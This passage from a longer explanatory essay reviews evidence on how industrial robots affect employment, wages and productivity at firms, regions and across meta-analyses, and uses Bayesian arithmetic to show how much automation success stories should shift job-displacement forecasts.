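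In the same model, automation has a fixed cost. A firm with more orders can spread this cost over more units, so a rise in demand makes robots worth buying.

#### Growth before the robots

Bonfiglioli and colleagues used French customs and company records from 1994 to 2013. Of 57,110 manufacturers with more than ten employees, 859 imported robots at least once. In a simple comparison, firms that had imported robots had 10.6 percent more employees, which is about the same result as in the other studies.

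The timing of the growth roughly fits a different interpretation, in which growth led firms to buy robots and the robots then held back hiring. Over the four years leading up to the year before the first import, sales and employment both grew about 9 percent more at future importers than at other firms. Five years after the import, neither sales nor employment was detectably different, relative to other firms, from the year before it, although value added per worker was about 6.5 percent higher.

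#### A measure of exposure to robots

To separate the effect of robots from the effect of demand, Bonfiglioli and colleagues needed a variable that makes a firm more likely to automate but is unrelated to its orders. They built one from characteristics that firms and industries had at the start of the period.

A firm's replaceability score is the average of its workers' occupational scores, based on its workforce in 1994. The scores for 29 French occupations come from a list of occupations whose titles match tasks that robots do, such as welding or painting. Unskilled industrial workers scored 0.70, skilled industrial workers 0.375 and drivers zero. A firm with many unskilled production workers therefore scores higher than a firm in the same industry that outsources its assembly.

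Bonfiglioli and colleagues then measured how well robots suited each firm's narrowly defined industry, using the value of other firms' imported robots relative to all their capital. They left out the firm itself so that its own purchases couldn't affect the measure. Robots make little difference to a firm unless they suit its industry and can replace many of its workers, so the researchers multiplied the two measures to get each firm's exposure to robots.

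Finally, they compared the long-run growth of 36,584 firms with different exposure, holding constant industry, initial sales, whether the firm imported or exported, and each of the two measures separately. A firm's mix of occupations in 1994 can't be a response to an order it won in 2003. More exposed firms were more likely to import robots later.

Moving from an industry at the 25th percentile of suitability to one at the 75th lowers employment growth by 0.36 percentage points a year for a firm at the 75th percentile of replaceability, relative to a firm at the 25th. Over ten years, this comes to about 3.5 percent of the first firm's jobs. By the same comparison, its value added per worker grows about 1.2 percentage points a year faster. Exposure had no clear effect on sales.

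In an appendix, Bonfiglioli and colleagues split the relationship between robot adoption and employment into two parts. Adoption that resulted from exposure was associated with employment growth 2.8 percentage points a year lower at adopters than at other firms. Adoption for other reasons, which they attribute to demand shocks, was associated with growth 5.3 points a year higher. A simple comparison of adopters with other firms shows only the sum of the two, a positive relationship of about 2.4 points.

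#### How strong the challenge is

The split depends on the doubtful assumption that exposure affects employment only by leading firms to import robots. Under that assumption, the full effect of adoption would be to lower employment growth by an implausible 54 percentage points a year, with a wide margin of error. Bonfiglioli and colleagues scale this down to 2.8 points because exposure explains only about 5 percent of the variation in adoption.

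The effect of exposure on jobs was the same among firms that never imported a robot, which is a further reason for doubt. Some of these firms may have bought robots from French suppliers. Others may have lost business to competitors that automated, in which case the job losses came from business stealing and are weak evidence about adopters. Or firms with many unskilled production workers may have shrunk for unrelated reasons, such as cheap imports, in the same industries where robots were common. Bonfiglioli and colleagues tested several such explanations by adding controls for trade, the products that firms exported and the skills of their workers, and the result remained. But it disappeared when they counted other handling and welding machinery as robots, and when they measured suitability with US data on 13 broad sectors.

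Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from French data in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*. They studied a wider range of modern machinery and relied on productivity changes at foreign suppliers. If a German machine maker becomes more productive, its existing French customers get better or cheaper machines than firms that buy from other makers, for reasons unrelated to the French firms' own orders. Among such customers, a 10 percent increase in automation raised employment by 3.7 percent.

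Competitors again lost jobs. Total employment still rose in industries that faced strong import competition, presumably because many of the competitors that lost business were abroad. The effect was not significant in industries with little import competition. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that the two French studies differ because general machinery complements workers more than robots do, and their own result for the broader category of machinery supports this.

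Koch and colleagues partly address the demand-shock problem in the 2020 version of their paper. In estimating productivity, they assume that a firm can't install robots immediately after a surge in demand. That seems reasonable for a sudden order, but it helps less if demand has been building for four years, as it seems to have done at French importers.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that demand explains much of adopters' growth and that robots destroy jobs at the firms that buy them, but their case for the first claim is stronger. The early growth is visible in their data and, less clearly, in the Spanish data. The job losses depend on a measure of exposure that may also reflect other factors. A forecaster should therefore treat the familiar 10 percent gain as a description of the kind of firm that buys robots, and remain unsure whether the robots themselves raise or lower the buyer's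 headcount.

### How these effects compare with a 90 percent cut

| Study | Change in employment at adopters | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, Koch and colleagues | +10% | −10% when robot users have half of sales |
| France, Acemoglu and colleagues | +10.9%, or +5.4% weighted by hours | −2.5% per 10 points of exposure |
| France, Bonfiglioli and colleagues | −2.8 points a year from exposure alone | Not estimated |
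| France, Aghion and colleagues | +3.7% per 10% more automation | Lose jobs |
| Portugal, Tiedtke | +9%, or −17% weighted by hours | Not estimated |

None of these effects comes close to the 90 percent cut in the Dongguan story. At a firm with 1,000 workers, that cut would eliminate 900 jobs. The average Spanish adopter of that size would have gained about 100 jobs relative to similar firms, and a large Portuguese adopter would have lost 250 to 300 after five years. If employment fell by 2.8 percent every year, it would take about 80 years to fall by 90 percent.

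These are averages, so a few firms in the data may have cut nearly everyone. But a firm can also cut 90 percent of the labor on one line while its total employment grows. In Spain, adopters' output rose by about 25 percent and their employment by 10 percent, so the average adopter used 12 percent less labor per unit. If robots eliminated 90 percent of the labor in the tasks they took over, they would produce that saving by taking over tasks that made up only about 13 percent of the firm's labor. Output then has to grow by about 14 percent to keep employment level, and the average Spanish adopter's output grew by more.

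## Regional, industry and pooled evidence on robots

Regional employment counts include workers at the firms that buy robots, at the local competitors that lose business to them, and at the shops that depend on factory wages. Economists using these counts have found that areas more exposed to robots lost jobs in the United States and China, while in Germany new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs.

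### How researchers assign robots to places

Nobody publishes a count of the robots in each town. The International Federation of Robotics counts them by country and industry, so researchers predict where they went from the industries that each area specialized in beforehand. For each industry, they multiply its earlier share of local jobs by the number of robots it added per 1,000 workers nationally. The sum over all industries is the area's exposure. Here are two invented towns:

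| Industry | Share of jobs, town A | Share of jobs, town B | New robots per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 30% | 5% | 20 |
| Food | 0% | 20% | 1 |
| Everything else | 70% | 75% | 0 |
| **Exposure** | **6.0** | **1.2** | |

If the share of adults with jobs then falls by 2 percentage points more in town A than in town B, the estimated effect is a fall of 2 ÷ 4.8, or about 0.4 points, for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. Economists call this a shift-share design. They use the earlier industry mix because robots may change the later one. If town A's car plant automated and cut most of its workers, the later mix would make the town look much less exposed than it was.

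The measure is only a prediction, and the car plant in town A may never have bought a robot. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, warn that the measure relies on strong assumptions about how robots are spread across a country. They add that the federation's data treat a robot installed in 1993 as equal in quality to one installed in 2021.

A more serious problem is that town A, unlike town B, is a car town. If car plants closed because of imports, or because their owners moved production to a cheaper country, town A would lose jobs and the estimated effect of robots would include those losses. Researchers can adjust for the causes they have data on. Many also use robot purchases by the same industries abroad in place of domestic ones, which removes the influence of purely domestic causes, such as a labor dispute. This substitution doesn't help with a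 shock that hit carmakers everywhere and led them all to automate.

Migration also complicates the results. If people who lose their jobs move away from a town, the share of remaining residents with jobs may recover even though the town has shrunk.

Even a perfect regional comparison would measure only the difference between more and less exposed areas. Suppose robots make cars cheaper, and families in a more exposed town and a less exposed town spend the savings in restaurants. Both towns gain restaurant jobs, but the comparison leaves out these gains because they don't change the difference between the towns. A forecaster who needs a national total therefore has to add an estimate of these shared effects, which usually comes from an economic model.

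### The United States, 1990 to 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied this design to US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They combined each zone's earlier employment in 19 industries with the growth of robots in those industries. They used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the US to isolate the part of that growth that came from better technology.

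One more robot per 1,000 workers, about the US increase from 1993 to 2007, lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. In a place with 1,000 workers and about 1,550 adults, 0.39 percent of the adults is six people, so each additional robot reduced local employment by about six jobs. Some of these jobs were in construction, retail and personal services, where demand fell because factory workers had less to spend.

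The US estimate is similar to the six to eight workers per arm that Changying's manager claimed, but this is a coincidence. He was counting people beside the machine, whereas the US estimate also includes any jobs the plant added elsewhere and jobs lost in local shops.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then used a model to add the benefits that robots in one zone bring to the others, such as cheaper goods and higher income from capital. This nearly halved the estimated effect, to 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages, or 3.3 jobs lost per robot. MIT Sloan put the national loss at about 400,000 jobs, roughly 0.3 percent of US employment. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model's assumptions about trade between zones.

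Several checks support the local result. Between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, the more exposed zones had not been doing worse than others. Industries that adopted many robots were not, in general, the ones most affected by Chinese and Mexican imports or by offshoring. The result did not depend on carmakers, which had 38 percent of the robots, so it does not mainly reflect the decline of car towns. Investment in computers and other capital had no similar negative effect on jobs.

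This evidence makes the simplest alternative explanations unlikely, so the losses are probably at least partly due to robots. It doesn't rule out a shock that began after 1990, hit the same industries in Europe and America, and was unrelated to anything the researchers controlled for. The estimate also covers a period that ended in 2007, when robots were less capable and US industry had far fewer of them.

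### Germany, China and Slovakia

German factories installed many more robots per worker than American ones, yet total employment did not fall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design with administrative records and found that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. An earlier presentation, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 jobs over the two decades to 2014. This was nearly a quarter of the decline in German manufacturing employment.

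Most people already working in the factories kept their jobs, and many took on different tasks with the same employer. Dauth and colleagues suggest that German firing costs gave employers a reason to retrain them. Manufacturers cut back by hiring fewer young people entering the labor market. A forecaster who looked only at layoffs would have missed most of the displacement effect.

The evidence from China is less favorable to workers. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang predicted exposure to robots from local industry mixes in much the same way and followed people in a national household survey during the 2010s. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (2022), they report that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 7.5 percent and hourly earnings by 9 percent. The losses were largest among less educated workers, men, and people in middle age or older. Some workers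 retired early, and others took technical training.

People who kept their jobs worked 14 percent more hours, so total hours of work may hardly have fallen. These percentages also don't show that a robot eliminates more jobs in China than in the US, because the Chinese estimate is per standard deviation of exposure and the US estimate is per robot per 1,000 workers.

Slovakia makes more cars per person than any other country, which should make it a good place to look for workers displaced by robots. *Engines of Change* (Bělín 2026), a working paper from the Prague economics institute CERGE-EI, uses social security records for nearly all Slovak jobs from 2004 to 2022. It compares workers by industry rather than by region, and predicts each Slovak industry's robot adoption from adoption in eight countries outside Europe.

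The effects were tiny. Growing exposure to robots accounted for about 0.8 percent of wages in 2019. From 2004 to 2010 it accounted for 0.9 percent of dismissals, or roughly 2,600 of the 292,000 in 2010. In later years its effect on dismissals was indistinguishable from zero. Bělín takes this as a sign that robots raised productivity enough to offset displacement, but he did not estimate productivity.

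Bělín's main results cover people who already had jobs. In Germany those people were largely safe too, and the losses appeared in hiring. To check for this, Bělín separately estimated how many people firms employed in occupations that robots could affect. He found no consistent decline, but these estimates were much less precise and relied on a survey that began only in 2017. The Slovak evidence against mass dismissals is therefore strong, but the evidence against a slow fall in hiring is considerably weaker. Because the study compares industries, it also can't show whether shops in a car-making town gained or lost.

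### Why the signs differ

| Country | What the researchers compared | Effect of robots on employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commuting zones | Six local jobs lost per robot, or 3.3 nationally |
| Germany | Local labor markets | Two manufacturing jobs lost per robot, offset in services |
| China | People in more and less exposed areas | 7.5% lower per standard deviation of exposure |
| Slovakia | Workers in more and less exposed industries | Close to zero |

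Robots reduced manufacturing employment in both the US and Germany, so the two countries' results are more similar than the headlines suggest. They differ in the service sector, where the US losses spread to shops and builders. A plausible but unproven explanation is that German factory workers, who mostly stayed employed, could keep spending at local businesses.

Exports may also matter, because some of the jobs lost to German carmakers' business stealing are abroad and don't appear in German data. Losses can also cross borders through supply chains. Artuc and colleagues, whose work Guarascio and colleagues summarize, found that robots in the United States reduced employment in parts of Mexico that depended on foreign investment.

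Slovakia's car industry was expanding quickly, from 47,000 employment contracts in 2004 to 84,000 in 2022, according to Bělín's records. Many of the robots went into new or enlarged plants, where they could not replace existing workers. Without robots, the carmakers might have hired more people at these plants, or they might have built the plants somewhere else.

China had many workers in simple manual jobs and fairly low wages for most of the period. Replacing low-paid workers saves less money, so robots there may have been closer to so-so technologies. This explanation fits the task framework, though no one has tested it by comparing these four studies directly.

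Differences in method also explain some of the disagreement. In the US, Mann and Püttmann measured automation by patents instead of robots and found that it increased local employment, mainly in services. Guarascio and colleagues report that simple comparisons tend to give more favorable results for jobs than studies that try to isolate the effect of technology. Estimates over longer periods tended to be more negative, although this pattern was less robust. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat the American and German results as fixed properties of the two countries.

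### China's manufacturing employment since 2013

Manufacturing employment in China fell 16 percent between 2013 and 2018, from about 125 million people to 105 million, according to the country's official economic censuses. Over the same period, the number of industrial robots in the country rose from about 130,000 to 650,000. Commentators sometimes cite the fall in employment as proof that robots reduce the number of factory jobs.

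The additional 520,000 robots would each have had to replace 38 people to account for all 20 million jobs, and no estimate in these studies is close to that. At the American national rate of 3.3 jobs per robot, the robots would account for 1.7 million jobs, or 9 percent of the fall, and at the local rate of six, 3.1 million, or 16 percent. The American rates may not apply to China, but even at eight workers per robot, the top of the Changying manager's range, robots would explain only about a fifth of the decline.

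A narrower official series, which excludes private domestic companies, shows a larger fall in manufacturing employment, from 52.6 million in 2013 to 38.3 million in 2019, or 27 percent. Part of that fall comes from workers who moved to private manufacturers, which the series doesn't count. The series then stayed at about 38 million until 2021, while yearly robot installations nearly doubled. If robots were the main cause of the earlier fall, we would expect a further drop in those years, though the pandemic export boom may have hidden it.

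Several other things reduced factory employment after 2013:

- The population aged 15 to 59 was shrinking, and many young people preferred delivery and other service work to a production line.
- Rising wages led makers of clothes, shoes and some electronics to move work to countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh.
- Exports grew more slowly than in the 2000s, and from 2018 the US imposed tariffs on many Chinese goods.
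- The government closed surplus steel capacity and shut polluting factories.
- Manufacturers hired outside firms for transport, cleaning and security, which moved some jobs into services on paper.
- Factories bought a great deal of machinery that isn't robotic, such as numerically controlled machine tools.

These causes overlap. A labor shortage raises wages, and higher wages encourage companies both to buy robots and to move abroad. Automation, including ordinary machinery, probably explains more of the decline than robots alone. But a national total can't separate its effect from those of the other causes, and a forecaster who attributes all 20 million jobs to machines would badly overestimate the displacement effect.

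### Productivity across industries

The best-known estimate of what robots add to productivity comes from Graetz and Michaels (2018), who compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. According to Schneider's literature review, they calculated that without robots, labor productivity would have been 5.1 percent lower by the end of the period. That is about 0.36 percentage points of growth a year over 14 years. The gain came from higher output rather than fewer hours worked, although the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

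This is a substantial contribution for a single technology, but it is much smaller than the gains in success stories such as Changying's. Both can be true, because a polishing line is a tiny part of an industry and most industries have few tasks that suit a robot so well.

Even 0.36 points may be too high. Bekhtiar and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with only manufacturing and mining, the industries that use robots much, and the estimated effect on labor productivity fell by half. The estimated reduction in prices was also no longer statistically significant.

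The choice of industries matters because many service industries have almost no robots and slow productivity growth. Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in factories and 1 percent in services, for reasons unrelated to robots. Across all industries, those with robots will have grown 2 points faster. Comparing factories that have many robots with factories that have few avoids crediting robots with that gap. If half the original effect is right for the whole economy, robots added about 0.18 points a year to productivity growth, or 2.5 percent over the period.

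Later research does not suggest that the gains grew as robots spread. Schneider cites work by Almeida and Sequeira, who extended the comparison to more countries and to 2017 and found much smaller productivity effects after 2008. Capello and colleagues found no productivity effect in 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017. They suggest that workers who left manufacturing moved into less productive sectors, so factories could become more efficient while the region as a whole did not.

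### Combining studies and testing for publication bias

With dozens of studies available, a forecaster could find one to support almost any view. A meta-analysis instead combines all the estimates that meet stated criteria. It can also test for publication bias, the distortion that arises when studies with certain results are more likely to be published.

The estimates first need a common unit, because one study may measure jobs per robot and another the percentage change in wages. The meta-analyses of robots convert each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

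*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error (its typical random error), and *df*, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. An estimate with a *t* of −2 and 396 degrees of freedom becomes −2/20, or −0.1. With 9,996 degrees of freedom, the same *t* becomes −0.02, because a much weaker relationship can produce the same *t* in a larger sample.

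The test for bias then relates each estimate to its own standard error:

*r* = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error of *r*) + random error

If researchers publish everything, imprecise studies will scatter widely but evenly around the true effect, and the slope β₁ will be about zero. But suppose the true effect is zero and journals accept only significantly positive results, which have to be about twice their standard error. The following three invented studies just make it into print:

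| Study | Standard error | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Their average is 0.11, which looks like a real effect. A line through the three points has a slope of 2, which measures the bias, and an intercept of zero. The intercept β₀ estimates what a study with no random error would find, and in this example the estimate is correct.

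A slope can arise without bias, though. Small studies might focus on places where robots really have larger effects, and the methods that isolate the effect of technology are often less precise than simple comparisons. The intercept can also be quite uncertain, because it is an extrapolation to a perfectly precise study.

### What the pooled estimates show

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) combined 644 employment estimates from 33 studies in *Robots vs. Workers*, the published version of their working paper, and concluded that the overall relationship between robots and employment was minimal. Schneider's revised paper has 1,849 productivity estimates from 85 studies, up from 1,813 estimates in the first version. The table gives the main results for both outcomes and for the 195 wage estimates that Guarascio and colleagues took from the same literature. The employment and wage tests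 count every estimate equally, while the productivity test gives more weight to precise ones.

| Outcome | Simple average | Slope (bias) | Intercept (effect beyond bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.02 | −0.5, not significant | 0.006 |
| Wages | −0.03 | −2.0 | 0.044 |
| Productivity | 0.09 | 2.1 | 0.007 |

By the convention Schneider uses, a partial correlation below 0.07 is too weak to count even as a small effect, so all three intercepts are negligible.

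The evidence of bias is strongest for productivity. Of the estimates that Schneider collected, 57 percent were significantly positive and 3 percent significantly negative. Several versions of the test gave a slope above 2, which counts as severe bias. Using a different method, he estimated that significantly positive results were almost 20 times as likely to appear as significantly negative ones, and about six times as likely as positive but insignificant ones. Economists generally expect new technology to raise productivity, so authors and journals may regard a negative result as a mistake.

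Robots may still raise productivity more than the corrected figure suggests, for instance if the gains take longer to appear than most studies last. Schneider also found smaller effects in recent periods and in manufacturing, where most robots are. This suggests diminishing returns, presumably because companies automated the most suitable tasks first. Industry-level estimates were lower than firm-level ones, as one would expect from business stealing.

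Schneider works for the VDMA, Germany's machinery industry association, and Goethe University Frankfurt, and he notes that the paper gives his personal views. The association's services company publishes the International Federation of Robotics' statistics, which most of the studies rely on. A finding of small gains goes against robot makers' interests, so his affiliation is a reason to give it more weight.

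For wages, the bias seems to run the other way. The slope of −2.0 suggests that researchers were more likely to publish estimates in which robots reduced pay. But when Guarascio and colleagues gave more weight to precise estimates, the slope shrank to −0.6 and was no longer significant. A much larger meta-analysis by Jurkat and colleagues, *Robots and wages* (2025), used 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect close to zero and little bias overall, although authors who focused on the United States tended to select negative results.

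That finding is about wages and doesn't show that the famous US employment estimate is wrong. Forecasters should still be a little more skeptical of a striking American result, especially from a small sample. The test showed no clear bias in employment estimates in general, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

Published research probably exaggerates how much robots raise productivity and how much they lower wages, at least in the United States. Newspaper accounts of automated factories lean the same way, reporting enormous gains in output and enormous cuts in staff. A forecaster who checks a success story against a few well-known papers may therefore find more support for it than the full body of research would provide.

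### Averages near zero and local losses

The pooled employment estimate combines studies of firms, in which adopters often grow, with studies of regions and industries, which also count competitors' losses. No bias test can fix this limitation. If robots add jobs at the firms that buy them and remove as many elsewhere, the two kinds of study might average to zero, but that average wouldn't be the effect on any actual group of workers.

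Partial correlations also measure how closely employment follows robot use, not how many jobs each robot eliminates. Employment in a region depends on exports, interest rates, migration and much else. Each robot could eliminate six jobs, and robots might still explain only a small part of why some regions grew and others shrank, particularly if most regions had few robots. A correlation near zero is good evidence that robots haven't been a dominant force in labor markets so far, but weaker evidence about what happens in a place that installs thousands of them.

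Suppose a country has 100 regions with 100,000 jobs each. Robots eliminate 5 percent of the jobs in ten car-making regions, or 50,000 in all. Cheaper cars and new service businesses create the same number in the other 90 regions, about 556 in each. A forecaster who predicted no net loss of jobs nationally would be right. But the people who lost their jobs in the ten car-making regions may be too old, too poor or too attached to their homes to move to where the new jobs are.

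Guarascio and colleagues stress that the effects vary, with worse outcomes in the United States, in manufacturing and for middle-skilled workers. In Germany, where the net effect on national employment was near zero, the losses fell on young people who would otherwise have started factory careers. A forecast of gross displacement would have to count these people, even though they had not lost jobs, but a forecast of net national employment could be accurate without doing so.

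## How much a success story should move a forecast

A forecaster who knows the average effects of robots still has to decide what to do when a new success story appears. The case for barely reacting has three premises:

1. Some sites would succeed spectacularly whether machines were going to displace many workers or few.
2. Companies and reporters pick out the spectacular successes, so the forecaster would hear about one either way.
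3. Results at one site reveal little about how many firms will adopt the technology or what will happen to total employment.

All three are usually true, but they have exceptions, and some simple arithmetic shows how much the exceptions matter.

### An example with 10,000 sites

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

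A probability of 20 percent equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

Suppose 10,000 sites automate. About 10 of them (0.1 percent) succeed dramatically in a low-displacement world, compared with about 100 (1 percent) in a high-displacement world. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the world is high-displacement then reads a true story about one dramatic success.

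The chance that none of the 10,000 sites succeeds is about 1 in 20,000 in the low-displacement world and practically zero in the other. If reporters always find a success when one exists, hearing about a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.00005, and the forecaster's probability stays at 20 percent.

If the forecaster picks one site at random and an auditor finds a dramatic success there, the likelihood ratio is 10, because the chance of this was 1 percent in one world and 0.1 percent in the other. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of about 71 percent. But a random check finds a success only 0.28 percent of the time, and when it doesn't, the probability falls from 20 to 19.9 percent.

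The newspaper story counts for so much less even though in both cases the forecaster learns that a particular site succeeded. If reporters search all the sites and write about one success chosen at random, each site has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being named in either world, so knowing which site it was doesn't help the forecaster tell the two worlds apart.

Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* explains the general principle with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door that he knows hides a goat. The contestant's own door still has a one-third chance of hiding the car, so switching wins two times in three. If the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the two remaining doors would be equally likely to hide the car. The contestant sees the same goat in both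 cases but should draw a different conclusion because the host followed a different procedure. The paper adds that people often don't know the procedure. Forecasters who rely on press coverage usually don't know it either, because reporters seldom disclose how many factories they considered.

### When hearing of one success is informative

The first premise fails if dramatic successes would be so rare in the low-displacement world that there might be none. The table keeps the rate of dramatic successes at 1 percent in the high-displacement world and varies the rate in the low-displacement world.

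| Success rate in the low-displacement world | Chance of at least one success there | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high displacement, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 0.001% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 72% |

In the last row, hearing of one true success is slightly stronger evidence than a success at a random site in the original example. But this holds only if the story is true. If an exaggerated story had an even chance of appearing when no site had succeeded, the ratio in the last row would fall from 10.5 to 1.8, and the probability would rise only to 31 percent.

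Success stories about industrial robots belong in the top row. Huang found deep cuts at several Dongguan factories, so such results can't be very rare, and one more should barely move a forecast. A first success at a kind of work that many companies have tried and failed to automate could belong in the bottom row.

### When selected evidence is informative

Forecasters can take the second premise too far. *What evidence filtered evidence*, a LessWrong essay, discusses a "clever arguer" who reports only the facts that favor one side. The version on Read the Sequences warns against using this as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument is still some evidence. Similarly, a company that had automated nothing would have trouble showing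 outside engineers a working automated line.

A selected result can be more informative than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest of many results with a single result drawn at random. The highest result is the better guide to the underlying average when the random variation is normally distributed, but the random result is better when the variation is exponential, which makes extreme results more common.

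Suppose, in the normal case, that the 1,000 invented plants have an average gain of 5 percent in one world and 15 percent in another, with the same standard deviation of 20 points in measured gains as before. The gain at one randomly chosen plant is weak evidence of which world it is in, because the 10-point difference is only half a standard deviation. The best of the 1,000 plants has an expected gain of about 70 percent in the first world and 80 percent in the second. This top result has a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so the same 10-point difference is much easier to detect.

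To use this, the forecaster has to know how many plants the story was picked from. With 10,000 plants instead of 1,000, the expected best result in the 5 percent world is 82 percent, which someone who assumed 1,000 plants would take as proof of the 15 percent world. Forecasters rarely know the number of plants or how common extreme results are. *Strategic Sample Selection* therefore gives them good reason to find out how many sites a story was picked from, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the story alone. People may also fail to make the right correction. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier version of the theory, evaluators often departed from the theory's predictions, and researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

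### Thirty stories

Thirty reported successes sound much more persuasive than one. But in the invented example, either world could produce them:

- **High displacement with partial reporting.** There are 100 real successes. The press reports 27 of them, along with 3 exaggerated stories.
- **Low displacement with exaggeration.** There are 10 real successes. The press reports all of them, along with 20 exaggerated stories.

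If the forecaster considers these two patterns of reporting equally plausible, the number 30 has a likelihood ratio of 1. The patterns differ in how many of the stories are true, so the forecaster could have someone check five randomly chosen stories against output and payroll records.

| True stories among the five | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high displacement, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 99% |
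| 4 | 12.5 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.2% |

Five checks usually come close to settling the question, and they take far less work than auditing thousands of sites. They work this well only because the example allows just two possibilities. There could also be a world with 100 real successes where the press reports only 10 of them, along with 20 exaggerated stories. A third of the stories would then be true, as in the low-displacement world, and no number of checks could distinguish the two worlds.

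To find unreported successes, the forecaster has to sample sites instead of stories. A random sample of 300 sites would contain, on average, about three dramatic successes in the high-displacement world and 0.3 in the other. Finding none would lower the probability of high displacement from 20 percent to less than 2 percent, while finding three would raise it to 94 percent. Some statistical agencies already survey firms at random, though they seldom ask about individual production lines.

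### Existence proofs and rates

One true success story is enough to refute the claim that machines can't do a certain job, regardless of how a reporter chose it or how many other companies failed. A forecaster using a story this way only needs to check that it is true, which includes checking for hidden human labor, such as Presto's order takers abroad.

Forecasts of employment in a given year depend on rates, such as the share of employers that will have adopted the machines by then. A success story affects such a forecast only by ruling out the possibility that automation is infeasible. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that machines won't be able to do a job by 2035, and otherwise expects them to displace 100,000 workers. The expected displacement is 70,000 workers, and a true success story raises it to 100,000, an increase of 43 percent. If the forecaster already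 thought the job was 95 percent likely to be automatable, the same story would raise the forecast from 95,000 to 100,000, or about 5 percent.

If *q* is the probability that automation is infeasible, an existence proof multiplies expected displacement by 1/(1 − *q*). The same story can therefore justify a large change in a skeptic's forecast and almost none in the forecast of someone who already expected it. The formula assumes that the story doesn't change estimates of cost or the speed of adoption, and that the success covers the whole job in question. A robot that polishes one model of phone casing doesn't prove that robots can polish everything a factory makes.

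Adidas's Speedfactories showed that highly automated shoemaking was possible, but a forecaster who had taken them as a measure of how fast the industry would automate would have been badly wrong about shoemakers' jobs.

The third premise, that forecasters can learn little about adoption or net jobs from one site, can fail when the site is enormous, but it fails more often when the story includes full costs. Even if robots had really replaced 60,000 people at Foxconn in Kunshan, that would have been about 0.06 percent of China's manufacturing jobs. If the Dongguan helmet maker's equipment would have paid for itself in 19 months without a subsidy, other factories with similar work and wages had the same reason to buy it. A forecaster could then count those factories to estimate adoption, but still couldn't learn the net effect on jobs from the helmet maker's accounts.

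### Experiments on stories

People give selected success stories far too much weight even when they know about the selection. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five companies that had each reached a value of over $1 billion. One group saw founders who had graduated from college, and another saw founders of the same companies who had dropped out. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or dropout was more likely to found such a company, and earned a $1 bonus if they chose a founder who succeeded.

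The analysis included only the 1,317 people who had correctly answered questions about how one-sided the examples were. Even so, 87 percent of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who saw dropouts and 47 percent of those who saw no examples. Most were at least fairly confident. A forced choice between two options can exaggerate a small change in belief, but the confidence ratings also shifted a lot.

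Lifchits and colleagues also explain that a list containing only successes can support a valid conclusion only if it is representative of all successes and the reader knows how common the feature being studied is in the whole population. If 30 percent of a representative sample of fast-growing plants had robots, compared with 10 percent of all plants, robot users would be more likely than others to grow fast, but this wouldn't show that the robots caused the growth.

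*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Participants had to judge which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and they knew how likely each kind of clue was if either man was guilty. Some clues were equally likely whichever man was guilty, but participants still changed their estimates after 76 percent of them. The average change across all of these clues was 14 percentage points. When a message told participants that there was no new information, the average change was 5 points.

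Many people reset their estimate to exactly 50 percent, as if they had learned nothing so far. A forecaster who went from 20 to 50 percent after a typical factory story would make the same mistake, in effect using a likelihood ratio of 4 when it should be about 1.

A story can still have a small effect on people who know it is irrelevant. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people were given an analyst's opinion of an invented company and then told that the opinion was about a different company. Their estimates should not have shifted at all, but a bare opinion shifted them by about 1 percentage point, and an opinion with a story attached shifted them by 4.2 points. About a third of the difference came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them. In a further experiment, more neutral stories had no such extra effect.

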